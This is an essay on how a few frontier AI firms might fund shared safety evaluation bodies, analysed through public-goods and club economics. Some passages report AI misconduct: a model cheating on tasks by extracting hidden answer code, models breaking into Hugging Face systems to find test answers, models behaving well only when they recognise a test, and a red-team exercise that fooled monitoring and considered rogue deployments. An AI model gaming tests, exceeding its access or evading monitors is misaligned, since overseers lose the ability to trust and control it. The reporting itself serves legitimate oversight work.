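# Funding shared AI safety evaluation bodies among a small number of firms

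## What a shared evaluation body would do and who would pay for it

Safety evaluation means finding out how dangerous an AI model is and whether its safeguards hold, either by testing the model or by examining the company that trains it. Frontier companies, whose models are among the most capable, do much of this work in-house. They leave some of it to outside organisations (evaluators) because people have little reason to trust a company's claims about its own product. Several frontier companies would jointly fund a shared evaluation body that serves them all. It might employ its own testers or be a fund that hires evaluators.

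The companies already accept much of the case for such a body. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The agreement follows from a voluntary accord they signed in September. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". It pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for now, but thinks that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

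No one has set up a shared fund to pay for outside AI safety evaluation. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) reviewed the institutions that a working system of outside evaluation needs, and listed the administrator of a common fund among those that do not yet exist or have no mandate for the job. This is odd, because the companies are few and very rich, and one of them has publicly asked for pooled money. How odd it is depends on what the money would buy and how much would be needed.

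### What evaluators examine

Capability tests measure what a model can do, especially tasks that would be dangerous if it did them well. The nonprofit SecureBio, for instance, gives models 322 questions on practical laboratory virology, many of them about know-how that people normally pick up by working in a lab. One OpenAI model scored 52% before its release, higher than every human expert who had taken the test.

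Safeguard tests check whether a model's refusals, filters and monitoring software work. The evaluator wants both a model as close as possible to the one customers will get and a version without these protections, since an attacker may find a way to remove them. SecureBio requests both as a matter of policy, and had both for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the unprotected version identified a way past some of the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though a malicious actor would find it inconvenient to carry out.

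Alignment assessments test whether a model does what people intend, especially when it could take a shortcut. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Alignment assessments are probably the least reliable kind of evaluation, because a model that recognises a test can behave well while being tested. In a statement included in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that believe no one is watching.

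Audits of company practice cover more than the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can do harm without reaching the public, so an auditor should also examine how a company uses AI internally, guards against theft and makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. At level one, the auditor relies on what the company chooses to provide and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while at level four the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

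### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes something close to a shared evaluation. Over the same month, METR put the same question to four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which use AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) for their own engineering. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and whether they could keep it going once people tried to stop it.

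Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers, and non-public information about how the company uses and monitors AI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR then ran six benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks), four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

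METR also drew on a separate exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and a current model has to do its hard thinking in text that monitors can read. METR therefore concluded that it would be very hard for a model to do what the researcher did.

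METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR published the joint report in May. The companies received a draft a week ahead but had no right to approve it. They could drop out silently at any point before they approved disclosures. Four companies stayed to the end, and the process was designed so that outsiders could not tell whether any others had dropped out. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

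People are probably the scarcest resource for this work. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for official recognition of evaluators, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

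METR also needs computing power, but it does not pay for all that it uses. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, AI companies supply METR with tokens while donors cover its budget. Tokens are the small fragments of text in which companies measure use of their models. METR charges no fee, so no invoice shows what a month of this work would cost on the open market.

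Time and access vary widely between evaluations. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and ran five tasks. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, although 20 or more are often necessary according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators. By contrast, METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed its staff, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

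### What a shared body could do

A shared body could develop test methods, run tests on each company's models, or set standards for evaluators. These activities have different cost structures, though people tend to call them all "evaluation".

An evaluation method costs money to develop but can then be used on any number of models. SecureBio's virology questions work as well on a Google model as on an OpenAI one. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at very large scale, for use by others, including at least one government unit. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as a "shared measurement infrastructure" that companies use to assess themselves, customers use to choose a product, and regulators use to decide when to step in. This infrastructure needs upkeep, because tests become too easy for newer models and someone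 has to check that a test measures what its designers think it measures. Kalkar and colleagues point out that no reliable method exists yet for some questions, and they want evaluators to disclose this.

Testing costs recur with every model. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version needs review when the company updates it, and they cite a figure of about two months between releases at the leading companies. If five companies each release six models a year, and each model gets the 20 business days in AEF-1, that makes 600 business days of testing a year, or two to three evaluations under way at any time, not counting audits of the companies' practices.

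Setting standards for evaluators is cheap by comparison. The standards cover who is competent to evaluate what, how much access an evaluator needs and which conflicts of interest it must disclose. AEF-1 is an early attempt by evaluators to set such standards. Brundage and colleagues want stronger enforcement through an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. Having this body run evaluations as well would be a poor idea, because it would then oversee its own work, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend keeping the two roles separate. This largely rules out a single shared body that does everything.

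A shared body could be a standing laboratory or a fund. A standing laboratory employs testers, keeps its own equipment and builds up experience with each company's systems. METR is one, though the companies do not own or pay it. A fund employs few people and hires evaluators for each job, which is roughly how the European Commission already buys evaluation. The Commission has hired a consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI to monitor for three years how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio, a member of the consortium, will fit its virology test into the Commission's assessments.

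Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators bid for work by submitting a plan, and that the fund's administrator compare prices only among technically adequate bids. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the qualifications, but could not pick its own evaluator.

A fund can assign biologists to a biology test and security specialists to a security audit, while a single laboratory is unlikely to have experts in every field. But a fund needs evaluators to hire, and there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. METR is short of researchers despite having money, so a new fund might at first do little more than raise the salaries of existing evaluators. A laboratory that trains its own staff would slowly overcome this shortage.

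### Who could pay

Four kinds of funder could pay for evaluations. The evaluated company can pay an evaluator it chooses, as Anthropic does with Accenture, which is quick to arrange but leaves the evaluator dependent on its client. A group of companies can pay into a fund that someone else spends, which reduces that dependence but requires competitors to agree on how much each owes. Philanthropic donors can pay, as METR's do, which keeps company money out for as long as the donors stay interested. The state can pay, as the European Commission does with its consortium, in which case taxpayers fund the work and officials choose the evaluator.

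Real arrangements mix these. Donors pay METR's staff, but the companies control its access and supply much of its computing power. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Governments can do the testing as well as pay for it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models under voluntary agreements with companies, although as of May Congress had not established the centre in law (Insurance Journal, 2026). In June the president issued an executive order asking companies for access to models up to 30 days before release. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so public funding does not guarantee that the public will see them.

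### The frontier companies and why they are few

Five of the six companies that signed the accord are usually counted as frontier AI companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business began as xAI. The sixth, Nvidia, also trains models but mainly supplies chips to other AI companies.

The group has no clear boundary. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, which includes the leading Chinese developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests that METR ran on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family without the companies' involvement. A shared body could therefore run at least capability tests on such models without a contribution from their makers.

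In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules that would cover a narrower group of developers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, the rules would apply to companies that train a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The newspaper expected only a handful of companies to meet these thresholds.

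Computing power is the most obvious reason there are so few firms. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 300 years to reach Anthropic's threshold, so a developer needs thousands of them at once. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would reach it in 12 days, a large but no longer extraordinary undertaking. Remaining a leading developer costs far more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's list of Anthropic's actions that includes deals for $500 billion of computing power.

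Talent and data are harder to price. Most of the research happens inside the frontier companies, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish remarked in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, so a newcomer has to hire away the people who know how it works. Those people also have better tools where they are. Anthropic employees with access to its best unreleased model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews and may be unreliable, but even a much smaller effect would help the leaders stay ahead. A company with many users also has data that its rivals lack, because it can see where its model fails those users.

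Evaluation looks cheap next to these costs. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity for embedded evaluation, in which evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. That minimum is one five-hundredth of the figure for its computing deals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money", referring to who pays evaluators and on what business model. The size of the bill is a poor explanation for why the companies have not answered that question together.

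## Which benefits of safety evaluation can be withheld from firms that do not pay

Even a rich company may refuse to pay a small bill if it can get the same thing for free. Safety evaluators produce test questions, reports, certificates and warnings. Some of these are easy to withhold from frontier companies that do not contribute, but withholding others would be impossible or dangerous.

### Four kinds of goods

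Economists sort goods into four kinds by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. It is excludable if the supplier can stop people who have not paid from using it.

| | The supplier can shut people out | The supplier cannot shut people out |
|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Private good: a sandwich, a week of an evaluator's time | Common-pool resource: fish in the ocean, published test questions |
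| One person's use leaves as much for others | Club good: a satellite network, a seal of approval | Public good: a stable climate, a published test method |

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) uses the fish, the satellite network and the climate as examples in its version of this table.

Real goods fit the table only roughly. Most club goods become rival once enough people use them. Excludability can also change. The political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom held that it depends on existing technology and institutions, according to *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020). For example, a television station that learns to scramble its signal can start charging for broadcasts that anyone with an aerial used to get free. In safety evaluation, excludability can change simply because someone decides to publish test questions or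 keep them secret.

### How much of a public good to buy

A buyer of sandwiches stops when the next one is worth less than its price. With a public good, everyone uses the same unit, so the right comparison is between its cost and its value to all users together. The economist Paul Samuelson stated the condition for the efficient amount in 1954:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₛ = MC

MB₁ is the first member's marginal benefit, the most that member would pay for one more unit. MC is the marginal cost, the cost of producing that unit, and s is the number of members.

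Suppose five frontier companies could commission test methods at $2 million per method (all figures here are invented). Each company values the first method at $900,000 and each further method at $100,000 less than the one before, so none would buy even one alone. But the first method is worth $4.5 million to the five together, and the sixth is worth exactly $2 million, so the efficient number is six.

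The rule also covers ordinary purchases. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* gives the example of a person's bread, which is worth nothing to anyone else. Everyone else's term in the sum is therefore zero, and the person buys bread until the last loaf is worth just what it costs.

Samuelson's condition determines the total but not who pays. It holds whether each of the five companies pays $400,000 per method or one company pays for everything. It also gives no company a reason to contribute, since a company that pays nothing can still use all six methods.

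### Clubs

Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, pointed out that the condition also does not specify how many people should share the good. He thought that few goods, if any, are purely public, and that the interesting ones are worth sharing with some people but not with everyone. His main example is a swimming pool that costs more than it is worth to one person but is worth buying when several people split the cost, though it gets crowded if there are too many members.

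Buchanan therefore made each member's satisfaction depend on the number of members, N, as well as on the amount of the good, X. Two conditions have to hold for each member:

- Amount provided: u_X / u_r = f_X / f_r
- Number of members: u_N / u_r = f_N / f_r

Here u is the change in a member's satisfaction from a little more of something, f is the corresponding change in that member's costs, and r is money. The club meets the condition on the amount by enlarging the pool until the last improvement is worth as much to a member as it adds to that member's bill. It meets the condition on membership by admitting people until the crowding caused by one more would cancel out the saving on dues. If the members' payments also exactly cover the cost of the last unit, Samuelson's condition holds.

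A testing laboratory works like the pool. Suppose it costs $60 million a year and the members split the bill equally. A fourth member lowers each member's dues from $20 million to $15 million, a fifth to $12 million and a sixth to $10 million. Suppose each new member also delays the others' tests, which costs each of them $2.5 million. The club should then stop at five members, because a sixth would save each of the others only $2 million. With more testers, the delays would shrink and the club could take in more companies, so it has to choose the laboratory's size and the number of members together.

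Crowding is a practical problem for evaluators, because someone who spends a week on a Google model cannot spend that week on an OpenAI model. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50, and that of Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, at 15 to 20.

Club members pay because they would otherwise be excluded. According to *Retrospectives*, a historical article on Buchanan's theory, Buchanan wanted an arrangement in which people pay exactly what they want to pay for a shared good. Samuelson's analysis relied on a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes for society as a whole, but Buchanan denied that an outside observer could determine people's preferences. A swimming club with a locked gate doesn't need such an observer, because anyone who values the pool at less than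 the dues won't join.

Unlike excluding a person from a swimming pool, excluding a frontier company from safety evaluation can harm others. The company may release a dangerous model, which could harm the paying members along with everyone else. A shared evaluation body therefore has to weigh this danger before excluding a firm.

### Test methods and test questions

A published test method is a public good, since anyone can use it on any number of models. Its developer could instead keep it secret and charge for it, but then other evaluators could not check it for mistakes or run it on models the developer had no time to test.

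*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models why companies spend too little on such tests. In the model, a private producer captures only a fraction, α, of a good test's value to society. It stops investing when its share of the benefit from another dollar of spending falls to one dollar. If α were one fifth, the producer would stop when another dollar still yielded five dollars of benefit to society. Esposito and Zhang do not estimate α, so their model shows that companies underinvest but not by how much.

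Esposito and Zhang classify benchmarks in general as public goods. This fits methods better than lists of questions, which can be used up. In their model, a question's usefulness is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is its difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models already know what to expect. Because φ is highest when difficulty and ability match, a question loses its value when models outgrow it. It also loses its value when it leaks into their training, so each developer that trains on published questions makes the scores less informative for everyone.

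New questions are expensive because few people can write hard ones. Esposito and Zhang report that on the platform micro1, the premium experts earned over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The platform supplies this kind of labour to AI developers, so it benefits if such labour seems scarce, but the result is plausible.

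Test questions stay useful longer if they are kept secret, even from paying members, who could train their models on them. Although this secrecy makes the test look like a club good, members pay for the right to have their models tested and the scores believed, not for access to the questions. Unlike withholding the questions, which helps safety, refusing to test a company's model harms it. If a frontier company will not pay, the evaluator should probably test its public model anyway, through the same access that customers have. The company would then get a credible test free, but not tests of unreleased models or versions without safeguards, which require its cooperation.

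Tests have to be kept secret from the models as well. During an internal OpenAI evaluation, models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test they were taking, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing whether a test is any good. Esposito and Zhang want evaluators to hide the questions in use but publish how they write them, who the experts are, how they check for leaks and when they retire a test.

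### Reports on one company's model

A report on one company's model is mostly a private good. The company learns what to fix and can keep the result to itself. The work uses up scarce staff time, and the evaluator can refuse to do it without a fee. Direct payment therefore works fairly well for reports, at least as a way of raising money. If a company refuses to pay and gets no report, the effect on safety depends on how good its own testing is, which outsiders have little way of knowing.

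Some findings concern more than one company. Suppose a shared body finds a way around the safeguards of a member's model, and the same method works on a non-paying company's model. The body could easily withhold the finding, but that might harm people who have no part in the dispute over funding. It therefore has to warn the other company, which gets one of the most valuable products of evaluation for free. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) identifies an urgent need for infrastructure to pass on discovered vulnerabilities to the many affected parties.

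Finding something dangerous in a non-paying firm's model is just as awkward. The members compete with that firm and might profit if the body published the finding at once. It is usually safer to tell the developer first and the public once a fix exists, regardless of who paid. The body would need to commit to this rule before the first such case, when no member yet knows whose model will be at fault.

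The evaluation body has some reason to keep the details of a firm's model from rivals, even those that have paid. Blomquist and colleagues point out that technical measures for making AI safer are often closely intertwined with those that make it more capable, so a thorough report could help a competitor build a better model. The body can avoid this by describing the danger to other companies without explaining how the model works.

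### Seals and warnings

A seal of approval is the easiest product to withhold because its owner can sue companies that use it without permission. One company's use of the seal also does not prevent others from using it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), outside evaluation can help validate developers' claims, support purchasing decisions and increase public trust. A company that sells to banks or hospitals might well pay for a seal that offers these benefits.

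However, selling the seal only to members would make it less informative. Buyers would not know whether a missing seal meant that a model was unsafe or that the company had not paid. If every company that paid got the seal, buyers would learn nothing about safety from it. The body can avoid both problems by offering the assessment to any company for a fee and awarding the seal based on the result.

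A seal that customers or governments come to require also gives its owner power over who can sell AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body based on a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. The three companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. That accusation would be hard to rebut if smaller companies could not get their models tested on the same terms as the founders.

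Companies already treat warnings as a club good. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

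The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, its executive director told a hearing in June (Meserole, 2026). Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord but are not members. A jailbreak that the members have learned to block may therefore still work on SpaceX's models.

The Forum has some reason to stay small. A collection of working jailbreaks becomes more dangerous as more people hold it, and a company may admit fewer weaknesses to ten rivals than to five. Both are forms of Buchanan's crowding. But a description of a defence is much less dangerous than the attack, so members could share defences with everyone and keep the attacks among themselves. They could also brief governments voluntarily, an option that Frontier Model Forum (2026) discusses while calling for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing.

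Forum members also share some warnings whose purpose is to exclude other firms. These warnings concern Chinese competitors that train cheap imitations on the output of American models. US officials estimate that this copying costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Members would therefore have a commercial reason to share these warnings even if they did not care about safety, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would pay for evaluation.

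### A lower chance of catastrophe

If evaluation prevents an AI catastrophe, everyone benefits, including companies that paid nothing and people who have never used AI. No one can exclude them from this benefit, and protecting one person does not reduce the protection others receive. Blomquist and colleagues argue that, for this reason, markets may provide too little AI safety.

The computing power, money and skilled people used to produce safety are rival and excludable, even when the safety itself is neither. A shared body can therefore sell its testers' time while giving away the resulting protection. But turning away a company that does not pay leaves everyone less protected, so the threat of exclusion is least credible against the company with the most dangerous model.

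### One company's accident harms its rivals

Frontier companies also benefit from protecting their shared reputation, a benefit that is public within the industry but largely irrelevant to everyone else. People who cannot tell companies apart may blame all of them for an accident at one. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), described this shared reputation as a commons and measured it in the US chemical industry.

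Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured people, and tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each. The sample contained 735 companies. For each company, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market and counted any departure from that pattern as the effect of the accident.

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. An average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value before Bhopal, about 1.1% between Bhopal and the end of 1989, and a negligible amount from 1990. By then the industry's trade association had started Responsible Care, a programme that required members to inform the public about risks and to reach out to the towns around their plants.

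Barnett and King also found that after Responsible Care started, an accident at a member company did less harm to the rest of the industry. But members were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other companies. Members had paid for what Barnett and King call a "public good to the industry", which a chemical company could benefit from without joining.

Only 4% of the study's observations come from before Bhopal, probably about four accidents, so the figure of 0.3% is shaky. Other things changed around 1990 too, although Barnett and King found no clear sign that memories of Bhopal were simply fading. They did not measure how much the companies told the public, so their explanation that openness calmed people remains a guess. Earlier studies that they cite found that members of Responsible Care did not reduce pollution faster than other companies, so an industry can apparently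 repair its reputation without becoming much safer.

The same mechanism probably operates in AI. Barnett and King cite research by Slovic and Weber suggesting that a small accident in a poorly understood system can have larger social consequences than a deadly train crash, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. Frontier AI is poorly understood even by its developers. Regulators also tend to punish whole industries. For example, the US government charged all chemical producers for cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish who had polluted them.

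Nash found that the environmental codes of US trade associations emerged in industries that citizens and governments distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. Concern about a shared reputation also led American nuclear operators to set up a joint safety institute. Frontier companies therefore have a selfish reason to want their rivals evaluated. But Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, warns of free riding, because the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry. He also warns of adverse selection, in which the worst companies have the most to gain from joining a respectable programme.

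Good evaluation could reduce this shared benefit. If credible reports let people tell a careful company from a careless one, an accident at the careless company should do less damage to the other's reputation. Responsible Care had no outside certification at first, which may be why membership offered no extra protection. A seal based on real tests might protect a company's reputation, giving it a private reason to pay. Careless companies would have reason to prefer vague reports on the industry as a whole.

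### Whether taxpayers should pay

Esposito and Zhang conclude that governments should fund evaluation infrastructure as a public good, as they fund the measurement standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Published methods and the lower chance of catastrophe are public goods, and the industry's reputation is partly one. But a shared body could withhold seals, most warnings and reports on individual models from companies that do not pay, so these are not public goods. Companies would not necessarily refuse to buy them just because evaluation also produces public goods.

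But companies would buy too little of it even then. A report that a company commissions for its own use also protects its customers and bystanders, and the company has no reason to count most of that benefit. The same is true of a club. In the example of the test methods, five companies that cooperated perfectly would buy six. Suppose each method is also worth $1.5 million to people outside the companies. Samuelson's condition has to include that benefit, which raises the efficient number to nine, three more than the club would buy even if it served its members well.

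A government could close the gap with a grant of $1.5 million per method. The companies would then pay the remaining $500,000 per method and choose to buy nine methods. Taxpayers would cover three quarters of the cost of managing a risk that the companies create, and many taxpayers would reasonably resent this. A law requiring the companies to pay for all nine would produce the same amount of evaluation. A public good justifies spending more than the companies would choose to, but it does not determine who should pay.

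Independence is a stronger argument for public money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* holds that trustworthy risk assessments benefit from a lack of commercial ties to AI developers. This argument applies even to a report on a single model, which the company would gladly pay for and the evaluator could easily refuse to produce for free.

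## Why a small group can underfund something all its members want

A published test method, a lower risk of catastrophe and a better reputation for the industry all benefit a frontier company whether or not it has paid for them, so every company may want them and still contribute nothing. Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained when groups have this problem. He wrote mostly about large groups, such as trade unions and farm lobbies, but he also considered groups about as small as the frontier AI industry, and he expected most of them to spend too little on what their members wanted.

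### Olson's argument

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, set out to refute a common belief among social scientists, that rational and self-interested people who share an interest will act together to further it. His own argument runs as follows:

1. People form organisations mainly to further interests they have in common, since anyone can pursue a purely private interest alone.
2. When a group achieves a common goal, it cannot feasibly shut any of its members out of the result. The result is therefore a public good for that group, even if outsiders get nothing from it.
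3. Each member compares their own costs with their own benefits.
4. A member who pays for some of the good bears the whole cost of it but gets only a fraction of the benefit, because the rest goes to the other members.
5. Each member therefore stops paying too early, and a member who already gets enough of the good from others pays nothing.

Olson compared such a group to the firms in a competitive market. The firms all want a higher price and could get it by collectively producing less, but each would rather the others cut production. He also pointed out that no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary dues, despite its citizens' patriotism.

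Olson argued that overcoming this underfunding takes either compulsion or what he called a selective incentive, a reward or punishment that depends on whether a member has contributed. A shared evaluation body could use a seal of approval or a warning service as such an incentive, because it can withhold either from firms that don't contribute. Olson's argument assumes that non-contributors can't be excluded from the benefit, so it applies only to what the body cannot withhold.

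Olson then sorted groups by how much a single member matters. A privileged group has at least one member who gains enough to pay for the good alone, so the group will probably get some of it. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough that members notice if one of them stops paying. It may get the good, but only with some kind of agreement. A latent group is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and it gets nothing without selective incentives.

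The frontier companies are not a latent group, because if Google left a common fund, the other contributors would notice from their next bill. But Olson noted that noticing depends on information, and that a group can help itself by publicising who has paid. By contrast, METR designed its joint assessment of four companies so that outsiders could not tell whether a company had dropped out. This probably made it easier for companies to take part, but a fund that hid its contributors in the same way would lose much of the advantage of being small.

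### When one member pays for everything

Olson's condition for a member to pay alone is:

Fᵢ × V > C

V is what the good is worth to the whole group, Fᵢ is the fraction of that benefit that goes to member i, and C is the cost. The left side is the member's own benefit, so the condition means that the good is worth its full cost to one member. Olson used fractions to see what happens when more people share a given benefit and each fraction shrinks.

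Suppose six firms, A to F, value an evaluation body of fixed size at $30 million, $25 million, $20 million, $10 million, $10 million and $5 million a year (all figures here are invented). The body is worth $100 million a year to the group, and A's fraction of that value is 0.3.

If the body costs $25 million, A gains $5 million by paying for all of it, and the other five firms get $70 million of benefit for nothing. This is only barely a privileged group, since B would break even by paying alone. Olson conceded that even a privileged group could fail for a time if each member waited for another to pay, but he doubted that they would all keep making that mistake.

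If the body costs $40 million, A would lose $10 million by paying alone and every other firm would lose more, so no firm pays, even though the group would gain $60 million. The six firms are now an intermediate group. A and B could split the bill equally and both come out ahead. But so could A and C, or B and C on slightly different terms, so each of the three may wait for the other two to pay.

### When the budget can vary

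A real evaluation body could be larger or smaller. Let G be its annual budget in millions of dollars, and let each firm's benefit be its figure from the example times ln G, the natural logarithm of the budget. With this formula, every doubling of the budget is worth the same amount to a firm: about $20.8 million to A and $3.5 million to F. (The formula breaks down for budgets below $1 million, where it gives negative benefits.)

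An extra dollar in the budget is then worth 30/G dollars to A, 25/G to B and so on down to 5/G for F. A keeps adding money until its last dollar brings back exactly one dollar:

30/G = 1, so G = 30

At $30 million, another dollar is worth only 83 cents to B and less to everyone else, so none of them adds anything. A pays the whole $30 million. For the group as a whole, another dollar is worth 100/G, and the efficient budget is the one at which this falls to one dollar:

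100/G = 1, so G = 100

The body therefore gets less than a third of what the six firms would want to spend if they acted as one. Raising the budget from $30 million to $100 million would cost them another $70 million and bring them about $120 million of extra benefit.

| Firm | Benefit from a $30 million body | Payment | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $102 million | $30 million | $72 million |
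| B | $85 million | 0 | $85 million |
| C | $68 million | 0 | $68 million |
| D | $34 million | 0 | $34 million |
| E | $34 million | 0 | $34 million |
| F | $17 million | 0 | $17 million |

A pays 100% of the cost for 30% of the benefit and ends up worse off than B, which cares less about evaluation. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, although he regretted the word's moral overtones.

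A could threaten to cut its payment unless the others contribute. Olson thought such threats would rarely work, because the largest member suffers most from carrying them out. If A could bind itself in advance to pay nothing, however, B would fund a $25 million body. A would lose only a little evaluation and be about $24.5 million better off than before. A company that expects to be firm A therefore has a reason to look uninterested before the arrangements are settled.

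Inequality nevertheless helps the group. If six equal firms shared the same $100 million total, each firm's figure would be $16.7 million, and none would pay to raise the budget above that amount. No firm would be the obvious payer either, because any division of that amount among the six would be stable.

Olson saw the same problem on tenant farms. A tenant who pays for all the fertiliser but gives the landlord part of the crop will use too little fertiliser, unless the landlord pays the same share of the fertiliser bill as he takes of the crop. Likewise, if A had to pay 30 cents of every dollar in the budget, B 25 cents and F 5 cents, all six firms would want a budget of exactly $100 million. But each firm would then have a reason to understate how much evaluation is worth to it.

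### Money from outside

Suppose a foundation gives the body $10 million a year. A still wants a budget of $30 million and does not mind where the money comes from, so it cuts its own payment to $20 million. The total stays at $30 million, and the foundation has in effect given its money to A. Even a grant of $40 million would raise the budget by only $10 million, because A would stop paying.

*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyses a general model in which each contributor decides independently how much to give. It proves that there is exactly one equilibrium, and that a small transfer of wealth between contributors does not change the total given. The contributor who receives an extra dollar gives a dollar more, and the one who lost it gives a dollar less. For the same reason, if a government taxes the contributors a little and spends the money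 on the same good, they reduce their contributions by the amount of the tax and the total stays the same. Economists call this effect crowding out. Larger transfers can change the total, because they change who contributes.

Unlike their model, the six-firm example assumes that the amount of evaluation A wants does not depend on its wealth. Even a gift that costs the firms nothing therefore reduces A's contribution by the full amount of the gift. If A spent part of any windfall on more evaluation, the gift would raise the total somewhat.

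Outside money usually displaces only part of what others give. The theory of full crowding out assumes that contributors care about the total and not about their own part in it. Bernheim (1986) showed that this assumption has untenable implications. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that such a model cannot reproduce even the broadest facts about charity. In the model, the proportion of people who give shrinks towards zero as the economy grows, but people in large countries do give to charity. Andreoni concluded that donors must have motives besides concern for the total.

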